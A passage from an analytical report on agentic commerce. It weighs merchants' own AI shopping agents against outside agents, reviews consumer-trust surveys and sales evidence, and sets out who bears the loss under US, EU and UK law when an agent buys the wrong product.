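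To measure the additional sales, a merchant could randomly divide its products into two halves, give outside agents live data for only one half, and compare each half's total sales across all channels after a few months. It would have to keep close substitutes in the same half. Otherwise an agent might move a customer from one blue jacket to another, and the merchant would mistake this for a gain.

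### Doing both

Walmart has followed a combined strategy for some time. In a May article about its plans for agents, Walmart (2025) wrote that it needed new ways for outside agents to discover its products, including advertising tailored to those agents. It has since developed Sparky, connected its shop to ChatGPT and Gemini, and opened the gateway. Danker told Axios that shopping can now start anywhere.

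A retailer of Walmart's size hardly has to choose what to pay for first. Walmart (2026) reports about 270 million customers and members a week, so even a small improvement in its own agent can pay for a large team, and it can afford to work with several AI companies at the same time. Its example is good evidence that the two approaches are compatible, but it is little help in deciding which one a smaller merchant should take first.

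Nuvei also recommends both, with the merchant's own agent first and outside agents once the market demands them. But in its April article on Instant Checkout, it advised merchants to put their product catalogue in order first, then check that their payment systems can cope with traffic from machines, and then prepare to handle shoppers' consent. All three steps help a merchant sell through outside agents, and the list did not include building its own. The advisory board endorsed merchant agents only in July.

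The April order makes more sense for a merchant with few visitors, because hardly anyone would use its own agent. Nuvei's later order suits a shop that already has many visitors who leave without buying, provided its product data is good enough for an agent to answer their questions.

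## Whether shoppers would let a merchant's agent buy

A merchant benefits from an agent that can pay only if customers let it pay. Nuvei admits that few are ready to, writing in an article about its customer advisory board that consumer demand for agentic commerce "is not here yet". In one of its US surveys, 60% of people preferred to see how others use AI for purchases before trying it themselves. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, takes a similar view in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026).

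### What people say they would allow

Payment companies paid for most of the surveys on this question. Nuvei's *What the consumer path to agentic commerce looks like* covers Americans, and its *How Europe Pays* (2026) covers Europeans. Visa (2026) published its Trust Index in September, based on a Harris Poll survey of Americans in May. Adyen's *Over Half of US Shoppers Would Trust AI To Shop* (2026) has the most optimistic headline, though Adyen (2026) later published a survey of Australians with gloomier results. NMI's *Just 11% of U.S. consumers have used AI to complete a transaction* also covers Americans. Rojan (2026), in *Payments industry eyes growth in AI shopping*, reported on a British survey for the payment software company ACI Worldwide.

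These companies can use either result to sell their services. They can tell merchants to buy agent payments now if shoppers are eager, or to hire a payment company to reassure shoppers if they are afraid. Gartner (2026) and Forrester, which published *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, are research firms that advise businesses and have less at stake in the payments themselves.

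| Survey | Where and when | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuvei | US, no date given | Not given | 71% want to check a purchase before paying; 56% would not let AI spend any amount unless they approved it; 28% are comfortable with AI buying automatically |
| Nuvei | UK, Germany, Italy, Poland and Benelux, July 2026 | 5,000 | 67% want to review and approve every purchase; 19% are comfortable letting an AI assistant complete one |
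| Visa | US, May 2026 | 2,065 | 72% have used an AI assistant; 23% trust generative AI to handle payments for them |
| Forrester | US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | Not given | About 75% are uncomfortable letting an agent buy and pay autonomously, even within limits they set |
| NMI | US, summer 2026 | 1,000 | 70% say they must be able to review or override AI's decision; 10% would give AI full control over a purchase |
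| ACI Worldwide, reported by Rojan | UK, published July 2026 | 2,080 | 18% trust AI to act in their best financial interests |
| Gartner | US, January 2026 | 322 | At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for lower-stakes goods |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | US, Brazil and UAE, March 2026 | 5,241 | 61% would let an agent buy under some conditions; 6% would grant it full autonomy |
| Adyen | US, November to December 2025 | 2,000 | 51% would let AI handle the whole process, including the final purchase, once their preferences are set |
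| Adyen | Australia, March to April 2026 | 2,012 | 64% are uncomfortable letting AI complete a purchase; 26% are comfortable; 5% are fully comfortable letting it buy independently |

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. When Nuvei's American respondents described their ideal, only 7% chose automatic buying, including routine purchases within limits. But 28% said they were comfortable with an automatic purchase, 44% would let AI spend at least a small amount without approval, and 49% named at least one kind of product that AI could buy for them. These higher figures measure what people would tolerate rather than what they want.

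Adyen's 51% is of the second kind. It combines people who strongly agreed with people who somewhat agreed, and the phrase "once their preferences are set" suggests that the shopper stays in charge. In Australia, Adyen reported how many shoppers were comfortable instead, and the figure was half as large. The country, polling company and date also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Most of Forrester's respondents were uncomfortable even though they could also set limits and rules in advance.

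The 61% from PYMNTS Intelligence is high because it counts anyone who accepted at least one of several conditions. The most popular was a 24-hour cancellation window, at 22%. A merchant that offered only that window should expect something closer to 22% than to 61%.

Willingness also varies by country. In the same survey, 31% of Americans said they would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 12% of Brazilians and 9% of people in the United Arab Emirates. These differences may explain an apparent drop in confidence between two surveys by Riskified, a company that sells fraud protection to online shops. In the first, 70% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with agents making purchases. In the second, reported a few months later in early 2026, 55% were not comfortable. Riskified presented the first survey as global, while the second covered only the US and the UK.

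Some companies also choose respondents who are likely to be favourable. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025) surveyed adults under 66 who shopped online every month and held a payment card. The respondents also saw a video of AI-assisted shopping.

Visa's Trust Index doesn't show that Visa's name would persuade most people to let an agent shop. Trust was 23% for generative AI and 61% when the question was about Visa handling the transaction, but someone can trust Visa to move money safely and still not trust an AI model to choose a television.

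Survey answers about AI may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Only 19% of Nuvei's American respondents would let AI handle subscription renewals, although subscriptions already renew automatically. Many of those who refused probably pay for several subscriptions, so they may object to the word "AI" more than to automatic charges.

Even so, full delegation appeals to only a small minority in the surveys, and Nuvei's figures suggest that it appeals least for expensive goods. Only 18% of its American respondents set their limit above $50, so at most 18% would let an agent buy a $90 jacket without asking. While 28% would let AI buy groceries, only 16% would let it buy clothes. Kings and Priests, the fashion brand in the payment test, therefore faces a harder market for agent purchases than a supermarket does.

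### Trust in shops and in AI companies

Most of these figures are about AI in general, while Nuvei's argument depends on whether people would trust a merchant's agent. *Agentic commerce 101* acknowledges that merchant agents and outside agents "raise different trust questions", but Nuvei did not ask its respondents to compare the two.

The survey asked shoppers whom they trusted to handle AI shopping or payment tools securely. Brands they already shop with got 44% and retailers 37%, ahead of big technology companies at 32% and AI companies at 30%. This supports Nuvei's argument, but mostly for merchants with regular customers, since the 44% applies only to brands that shoppers already use.

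Banks and payment providers did better still, at 49% and 47%. Visa found a similar pattern in early 2026, when 36% of 2,000 American adults trusted AI systems backed by a bank and 28% trusted independent AI agents. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *More than just cash or cards* describes another Nuvei survey, in which 55% of Americans trusted payment methods more than the brand. A familiar payment button may therefore reassure a new customer more than the shop's name does.

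Other surveys are less encouraging for merchants. Forrester found that trust in shopping agents was low whichever company offered them. HomePage News' *Consumer Trust Lagging Adoption for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 46.5% of respondents in Riskified's later survey trusted no company to manage purchases for them.

Riskified also found that 31.2% preferred general AI tools such as ChatGPT for agentic commerce, while 27.0% preferred retailers' websites or apps. In Nuvei's survey, 58% would rather complete an AI-assisted purchase on the retailer's or brand's own site or app, and 12% on the AI platform. The same shopper could hold both preferences, for example by comparing jackets in ChatGPT and then paying on the retailer's site. Nuvei's finding is good for merchants, but it doesn't show that shoppers want an agent on the retailer's site, because an ordinary checkout page would also let them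 pay there.

### How many people use merchants' assistants

PYMNTS Intelligence reported that 22% of online shoppers had used a merchant's AI assistant to research their latest purchase, while 30% had used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product and 19% had used Google's Gemini. Since only 48% had used any AI, many must have used more than one.

The 22% is respectable, because a shopper can ask ChatGPT about anything but can use a merchant's assistant only where a shop has one. It is the total for all merchants, though, so a typical shop's share is tiny. The comparison with ChatGPT is also unreliable. A chart in the same report lists only 11% as having used a standalone AI platform for their last purchase, which is hard to reconcile with 30% for OpenAI alone. The chart describes the 30% as people who use OpenAI's tools for product search and doesn't link the figure to their latest purchase. If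 the 11% is right, merchants' assistants may already be ahead on actual purchases.

### What the assistants sell

Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cited an estimate from the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in incremental sales last year, about 2% of its business. Walmart said that people who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. The head of the department store chain Kohl's said that agentic commerce drew shoppers who spent more than average but was still small. Target's chief executive likewise attributed only a small amount of sales to agentic shopping.

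Amazon's figure is the most useful of these because "incremental" sales are those that would not have happened otherwise. Its accuracy depends on Kearney's estimate of what customers would have bought without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly. Walmart's figure compares different people. Someone planning a week's meals has more reason to open Sparky than someone buying batteries, and would spend more with or without it.

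The same problem affects a result from the Black Friday weekend of 2026. The Agile Brand Guide's *From Finding Deals to Filling Carts* (2026) reports data from the company Constructor in which shoppers who used retailers' AI agents were three times as likely to buy, and their orders were 13% larger on average. An assistant could produce the first figure without making any sales.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop, 200 to buy and 800 only to look. With or without an assistant, 30% of the 200 buy something and none of the 800 do, so the shop makes 60 sales. Now suppose 50 people from each group open the assistant. Its 100 users make 15 purchases, a rate of 15%. The other 900 visitors make 45 purchases, a rate of 5%. The assistant's users are three times as likely to buy, even though the assistant hasn't added any sales.

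Keen buyers have more reason to ask about sizes and delivery, so they almost certainly account for some of Constructor's threefold gap between users and non-users. Tannenbaum's randomised trial avoided this problem by counting all visitors, including those who never wrote to the assistant. Revenue per visitor rose 10%, far less than a threefold gap would suggest.

Comparing companies has a similar flaw. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopper agents grew sales 69% faster during Cyber Week than traditional retailers. That could mean growth of 6.8% rather than 4%. Brands that have already built an agent may also have better websites and larger advertising budgets, so they could have grown faster without it.

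### Who placed the orders on Black Friday

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Several large retailers were open to agents by November, so a shortage of participating shops explains this figure less well than it might explain the low use of Instant Checkout.

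NMI's finding that 11% of Americans have completed a transaction with AI looks high by comparison. Both figures could be right if most of those people did so only once, or if some counted purchases that AI only helped with.

The market for AI shopping agents was small, and an outside agent led it. Meta's Muse, which had been available for less than three months, placed 53% of AI agents' orders, according to data from the fraud-prevention company Forter in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that shoppers will first delegate purchases to merchants' own agents. But counts of agents' orders could miss those that a shop's own agent places on the shop's own site, because they may look like any other order.

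### A seller that appears to help the buyer

A merchant's agent speaks for the seller, but in conversation it can seem like the shopper's adviser. It asks what the jacket is for and how much the shopper wants to spend, much as ChatGPT would. If it recommends a €140 coat when a €90 jacket would do, the shopper may mistake this for neutral advice.

In a survey with the polling company Morning Consult, Visa (2026) found that an AI agent or tool had led nearly 40% of Americans to buy something they would not normally have considered. Some of these purchases were presumably good discoveries and others the result of successful sales pitches, but the figure doesn't separate them.

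Shoppers might accept a merchant's agent because they already deal with sales staff. They know that the assistant in a jacket shop wants to sell a jacket, and many still find the advice useful. In Riskified's 2025 survey, 38% relied on staff in shops and 36% trusted AI to influence their purchases, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Global Study*. A known brand also has a reputation to lose, and customers who feel cheated can shop elsewhere. Outside agents are not neutral either, since their owners may earn fees or advertising revenue from what they recommend.

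This is a good defence of a merchant agent that gives advice, but a weaker one of an agent that buys. A shop assistant can recommend a €140 coat, but the customer still decides whether to pay for it. An agent with permission to spend up to €150 can choose the coat and charge the customer for it, so the seller makes the buyer's decision as well as its own.

The risk that a merchant's agent will favour the shop depends on how much the agent gets to decide. It has little room to do so when it reorders pet food and the customer has already chosen the product, quantity and price, but a great deal when the instruction is "keep me in good running shoes".

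Shoppers seem less worried about AI's ability than about whose interests it serves. In the ACI Worldwide survey, 50% trusted AI to find the best available price, but only 18% trusted it to act in their best financial interests. When Adyen asked Americans what would matter most if they were to trust AI with the final purchase, 45% wanted it to aim for the lowest price and best value. Their worry is reasonable with a merchant's agent, which can offer the best value in its own shop but can't honestly promise the best value on the market unless the shop matches competitors' prices.

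A notice that the agent works for the merchant and recommends only the merchant's products would correct shoppers who took it for an independent adviser. But the agent would still serve the merchant's interests, and people soon stop reading notices they see every day. Explaining each recommendation would help more, and 41% of Adyen's respondents wanted to know how AI selected one product over others. The agent could show the cheapest item that meets the shopper's needs beside the one it recommends, and say whether a promotion affected the choice. The shopper could then decide whether the coat's thicker lining is worth another €50. Merchants may not volunteer to do this, because they would lose some sales of expensive coats.

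A right to decline would put more of the cost of bad advice on the shop. If customers can refuse a purchase before payment, or cancel it soon afterwards without a penalty, a shop that pushes unsuitable coats will have to handle many cancellations. In Nuvei's American survey, 84% said being able to cancel or reverse an AI purchase was very or extremely important. But people cancel only when they notice something wrong. A shopper who never hears about the €90 jacket has no reason to send back the €140 coat, so the right to decline is much more useful when the agent also shows the alternatives.

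Shoppers should also be able to decline the agent itself. In the same survey, 34% said they didn't want AI involved in their shopping at all. A merchant that replaced its ordinary checkout with an agent would risk losing those shoppers.

### What approval solves and what it costs

The simplest way to address the distrust is to ask the shopper to approve every payment, as PYMNTS says the July payment test did. Nuvei concludes from its survey that the winning design is "human-supervised automation" rather than full autonomy. Visa's Forestell expects consumers to need reliable experiences with a human in the loop before they accept anything more autonomous.

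Approval lets the shopper catch a wrong size or an unexpected price before any money moves. This could matter a lot to a merchant, because 60% of ACI Worldwide's respondents said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake. If an agent got 5% of its orders wrong, which is far better than the models did in Visa's benchmark, 40% of customers would have had at least one bad order after ten orders each (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If 60% of those customers gave up, the agent would have lost about a quarter of its users.

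Approval does less to address other worries. Fraud and unauthorised charges were a top concern for 76% of Nuvei's respondents, and approval helps only if the person approving is the cardholder. It also doesn't stop an agent from steering a shopper who doesn't know what else was available. Some people will approve out of habit, particularly after many good orders. When Nuvei asked for the single most important safeguard, 19% chose human approval, more than any other measure, but 33% said none of those listed would fully convince them.

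How inconvenient it is to approve each order depends on the purchase. Approving a monthly bag of pet food takes only 12 taps a year. But if a jacket comes back into stock while the shopper is asleep, the last one in medium may be gone by the time they approve it in the morning. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 20% would let an agent order automatically when a hard-to-find item becomes available, and 20% when a price falls below a limit they have set. These are among the more popular reasons to delegate, and also the cases where waiting for approval is most likely to lose the purchase.

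A merchant's own agent can avoid this problem because the shop can reserve the jacket until nine in the morning. An outside agent could do the same only if the shop let it make reservations. The shopper can also approve the purchase in advance by naming the exact jacket, size and highest price. The agent then has almost nothing left to decide, so the shopper has little to distrust, but the agent does little more than check for stock and pay.

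If customers want to approve each order, merchants also have less reason to pay a company like Nuvei for agent payments. An assistant can fill the basket and send customers to the shop's usual checkout, where a saved card or phone wallet already makes payment quick. In Nuvei's own survey, 40% wanted AI to help with research while they did the buying, and 19% wanted AI's help but wanted to approve each purchase. Only 7% wanted some automatic buying, which an ordinary checkout can't do.

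That share may grow. Nearly two-thirds of people in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey expected to use shopping agents at least occasionally within two years. But Forrester points out that Apple Pay, though convenient and secure, needed more than a decade before one in four American online adults reported buying something with it in the past three months. A merchant could measure how fast its own customers are changing by requiring approval for every order at first, then letting regular customers turn approval off for things they have bought before. The number who turn it off, and keep it off after the agent's first mistake, would be better evidence than another survey.

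## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Customers who let an agent buy without asking them first will eventually have to deal with a mistake. Neither merchants nor consumers are clear about who is liable when that happens, according to PYMNTS's highlights from the Sinha interview.

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a television for under $600 that supports HDR10+, the format of the family's videos. The agent orders a $550 set that doesn't support it. The card is genuine and the shop delivers the model ordered, so the only error is the agent's choice of television.

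The shop's loss depends on whether it gets the television back. Say the shop paid $440 for the set, sells it for $550, and spends $40 on each delivery or collection, so a sale that goes well earns it $70. If the shopper returns the set and the shop resells it as an opened box for $470, the shop loses $50. If the shopper's bank takes back the $550 and the television never returns, the shop loses $480 plus any chargeback fee, or the profit on about seven good sales, so even a shop that did nothing wrong may prefer to offer a refund quickly.

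### Unauthorised payments and authorised mistakes

Payment law mainly protects people against strangers who use their cards. In this case, the shopper gave the agent permission to pay but is unhappy with what it bought.

In the United States, the shopper's rights depend on the type of card. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment counts as authorised under this rule if the consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The shopper probably can't dispute that payment under Regulation E. FBT Gibbons attributes this to a law designed for two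 parties rather than to a deliberate policy.

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards and is more generous to shoppers. The payment is still probably authorised, because the agent only has to have appeared to have permission. But the shopper can dispute goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the issuer sides with the shopper, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects some shoppers who merely dislike an agent's choice to present their complaint as one of these disputes.

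The outcome of the dispute over the television would therefore depend on what the shop had agreed to deliver. The shop would have met its obligation if the order only named the model, but not if its own agent had accepted a request for a set with HDR10+.

The EU's Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 also require banks to refund unauthorised payments. They add a refund for some payments where the shopper had not approved the exact amount and could not reasonably have expected to be charged so much. That would help if the price were unexpectedly high, but a shopper who sets a $600 limit should expect a charge of $550.

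European shoppers have a much stronger right outside payment law. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though it can make the shopper pay to send the television back. The right depends on the sale being made at a distance, so it shouldn't matter whether the shopper or an agent chose the television. Since June 2026, the EU has also required online shops to offer a cancellation function on their websites.

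The United States has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule covers sales in people's homes and at temporary locations, not online purchases, so an American shopper who changes their mind about a television depends on the shop's return policy.

In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted that courts had not yet applied ordinary agency law to autonomous AI systems. The table therefore gives the likely outcomes under general rules.

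| Situation | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears the loss in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's agent chose the television | The merchant | The merchant |
| An outside agent chose it | The shopper, unless the shop accepts returns, the issuer upholds a dispute or the agent's provider pays | The merchant, if the shopper cancels within 14 days; after that, usually the shopper |
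| The shopper approved the exact television | The shopper, unless the merchant described it wrongly | The merchant, if the shopper cancels within 14 days; after that, the shopper unless the merchant described it wrongly |

### If the agent is the merchant's

A shopper who tells a shop's own agent about HDR10+ has in effect told the shop. Under section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every US state has adopted, this can create a warranty if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment to choose them. Someone who lets the shop's agent pick the television is relying heavily on that judgment. The shop can disclaim this warranty in its terms, but it would have more trouble disclaiming a specific promise, such as a message from the agent that the set supports HDR10+.

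Europe has similar rules, and shops can't use their terms to exclude them. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must be fit for a particular purpose the shopper made known to the trader. If they aren't, the shopper normally has 30 days to reject them for a full refund. The EU's Sale of Goods Directive also covers such a purpose if the seller accepted it, but usually lets the seller repair or replace the goods first. A British shopper who paid by credit card can also claim from the card company. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company jointly liable for the merchant's breach of contract or misrepresentation on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000.

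A merchant might argue that its agent, not the company, got the request wrong. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But a page linked in that answer explained that Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel.

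The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. Moffatt also read a false statement and then bought the ticket personally, whereas the shopper in the television case may have read nothing before the set arrived. The decision is therefore a good guide when an agent wrongly tells the shopper that a set has HDR10+, but a weaker one when an agent silently orders the wrong set, where the rules on fitness for purpose matter more.

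### If the agent belongs to another company

Now suppose the shopper had asked ChatGPT. The shop received an order for a particular model and sent it. If the listing was accurate, the shop has broken no promise, and the shopper's complaint is with the company behind the agent.

According to Goodwin, US payment statutes don't settle that complaint. A court would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every instruction, but the passenger could argue that the connection obviously had to be long enough to catch the second flight. The HDR10+ shopper has an easier case because they stated the requirement, but few people would sue over a $550 television.

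The provider's terms may also put the risk on the user. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that sends a customer to Paris, France, instead of to a conference in Paris, Texas. It discusses whether a disclaimer would be enough to make the customer bear the loss, or whether the risk of such mistakes is so well known that people accept it by using an agent.

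The shopper will therefore probably turn to the shop or the card issuer. Some shops have prepared for this. Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

Such a policy may not save the shop from a chargeback, even if the shop is right about the television. Davis Wright Tremaine explained that the merchant can lose the money unless it produces enough evidence that the shopper authorised the payment. With an outside agent, much of that evidence belongs to another company. Merchants are usually liable by default, though Albu (2026) reported from the May webinar with Triviño that liability is unsettled when an agent buys while the customer is absent.

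Large merchants can make the agent's provider accept this risk by contract, but Goodwin doubts that smaller ones have the bargaining power. A local electronics shop is unlikely to negotiate special terms with OpenAI.

A detailed mandate could both help and hurt the shop. If the mandate reaches the shop and lists HDR10+ as a requirement, it is good evidence that the shopper wanted to buy a television, but also evidence that the shop could have noticed the mistake. US contract law sometimes lets a buyer undo a mistaken purchase if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A shop that receives such mandates would be wise to compare them with its product data before shipping.

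### If the shopper approved the television

The shopper's approval improves the merchant's position, but how much depends on what the shopper saw. If the shopper approved a message that read "Buy this 55-inch television for $550?", the merchant can show that they agreed to the size and price. But if the merchant's agent sent that message in reply to a request for HDR10+, the shopper could reasonably assume the set had it. There would be much less to dispute if the shopper had approved a screen that read "HDR10+: not supported". Goodwin therefore advises companies to record what the consumer reviewed and when.

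Approval also protects a merchant from the shopper's mistakes. HDR10+ differs by one character from HDR10, an older and more common format, so a shopper could easily type the wrong name. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the law in almost every US state, people can undo a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. A merchant agent that shows the order before charging the card prevents most such claims.

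In Europe, approval doesn't remove the 14-day right to cancel, but merchants have another reason to ask for it. The Consumer Rights Directive requires an online shop to show the main features and the total price immediately before the order, and to make sure the consumer expressly accepts an obligation to pay. If the shop doesn't get that acceptance, the order does not bind the consumer. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that orders a television under an instruction from two weeks earlier. A shop can avoid this uncertainty by asking the customer to approve the actual basket.

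### What card networks and banks have decided

Visa was the first of the two big networks to include agents in its public rulebook. It released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti's *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) describes the framework as covering providers that buy things for consumers on instructions given in advance. These providers must register with Visa, verify the shopper's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records.

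The AI company TinyFish quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". In the television case, this would make it hard for the shopper to claim that a stranger had used the card. But a set without HDR10+ would still not be the one the shopper ordered, and a network's rules can't override a right under Regulation Z. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* also found no dispute category for agents' purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no field for what the shopper had asked the agent to do. The issuer would have to use a category meant for ordinary shopping.

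Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so merchants have to work out who pays from older rules on stored cards and disputes. Mastercard does have a system for recording what happened. Its *Verifiable Intent* describes a single record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the agent's dealings with the retailer.

Card networks' older rules fit a merchant's own agent better than an outside one. The rules distinguish payments that a cardholder starts from payments that a merchant starts later with the cardholder's permission, such as a subscription. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither description well. Nobody is present to authenticate the payment, and if the agent picks the merchant, the shopper may never have given that merchant permission to charge the card. But a shopper who uses the merchant's own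 agent can register and authenticate the card with the merchant before the agent starts looking. If the shopper later claims fraud, the merchant can trace the payment back to that registration and authentication.

Some banks have become more cautious:

- JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have handed over, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).
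- Wells Fargo now tells customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in late November.

American Express has taken the opposite approach. Albu reported that American Express's Agent Purchase Protection covers eligible customers and merchants against charges that result from an agent's errors. American Express both issues cards and runs its own network, so it can see more of each transaction than Visa can and can more easily tell an agent's mistake from a customer's regret. Because the protection is limited to "eligible" customers and merchants, it is unclear how many mistaken purchases American Express would pay for.

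PayPal still decides seller protection claims on the transaction itself, whether a person or an AI started it, and requires evidence such as proof of delivery. Proof of delivery would settle a claim that the television never arrived, but the family knows it did.

### Whether a record would settle the dispute

FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* describes how everyone in a dispute over an agent's purchase can have a plausible defence. The merchant filled an order it had reason to trust, and the payment company processed a valid payment. The agent's provider says the agent stayed within its settings, while the shopper says it did not do what they asked.

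In September, six banks called for agents' purchases to carry an auditable record of the customer's request, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that PYMNTS covered a day later, would add a record of the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted. It also halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The idea is that a shopper who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it.

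For the television, the record might show that the agent accepted the shop's fee for returning opened boxes. If the protocol counted $550 as a high value, the shopper would also have had a chance to stop the order. But a log of the terms alone would not be enough to explain why the agent ignored HDR10+, and even a complete explanation would not determine who should pay, though it would make a liability rule easier to apply once there is one.

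Companies in the market don't agree on what that rule should be. Worldpay, an acquirer like Nuvei, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. When a survey asked UK merchants about a disputed £2,000 purchase by AI, 24% said liability would depend on the circumstances and 21% wanted to share it, TechRound reported.

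### Whether liability can shift to the agent

In its April article on Instant Checkout, Nuvei predicted that once people truly delegate their purchases, liability will shift to "the agents themselves". The agent that starts a payment would be accountable for it.

Holding the agent itself liable would leave the shopper with nobody to collect from. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, take out insurance or be sued. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an automated system as a tool of whoever uses it, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case rejected the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

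In August 2026 a US appeals court also called a shopping agent "a tool, not a person", though for a different purpose (Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose assistant shopped on Amazon for its users, and a lower court had temporarily banned the assistant from the site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

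The court did not decide whether users are also responsible for whatever the tool buys. It considered only a federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and its Californian counterpart, and left open claims based on contracts or negligence. It also ruled at a preliminary stage and warned that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. The court came closest to the issue of faulty purchases when Amazon argued for keeping the ban because the assistant might not choose the best product or price. It found the evidence for this weak and abstract.

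Nuvei's prediction makes more sense if "agents" means the companies that provide them. A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company that large banks own. There is a good argument for making providers pay, because the provider is the company best able to make the agent check for HDR10+. But this was one panellist's opinion, and Visa's clause, Target's policy and Wells Fargo's notice all place responsibility on the customer.

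The prediction also complicates Sinha's advice, because a merchant that builds its own agent would take on the liability if it falls on whoever provides the agent. Nuvei was writing about OpenAI's checkout and probably meant outside agents, but the same reasoning would apply to a television shop with its own agent.

### More control and more liability

A merchant with its own agent can keep the whole conversation, including the shopper's request for HDR10+, the products the agent considered and the screen the shopper approved. When the shopper uses an outside agent, the merchant may have only an order number and a mandate. The fuller record will help the merchant if the shopper asked for the wrong format, but it will hurt the merchant if its agent ignored what the shopper asked for.

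The merchant can also prevent some mistakes. Its software can refuse to charge the card if the shopper asked for HDR10+ and the product data doesn't confirm it. The merchant can't add this check to ChatGPT, but it could reject an outside agent's order if the mandate listed the feature.

The trade is worthwhile if the merchant avoids enough mistakes to make up for paying for a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an outside agent buys the wrong television in ten of every 100 orders, and an American shop takes back five of them at a cost of $50 each, or $250 in total. If the shop's own agent is at fault, the shop may have to take back every wrong set. It would then spend less on returns only if its agent got fewer than five of every 100 orders wrong.

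A European shop has less to lose by using its own agent. If those ten shoppers cancel within 14 days, the shop has to take back all ten televisions, even though another company's agent chose them. If its own agent chose the wrong television for only nine of them, the shop would save money because it would have one fewer return.

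## What a merchant would have to build or buy

A rule that stops a shop from charging for a television without HDR10+ takes only a few lines of ordinary software, but it works only if the product database correctly records which sets have HDR10+. Much of a merchant agent depends on the shop's data and systems in the same way. The AI model handles the conversation, but the shop needs those data and systems to deliver what the agent offers.

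### The parts of a merchant agent

Few surveys cover how merchants obtain each part, so the last column is an estimate based mainly on what vendors offer.

| Part | What it does | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets requests and chooses the next step | Rented from an AI company |
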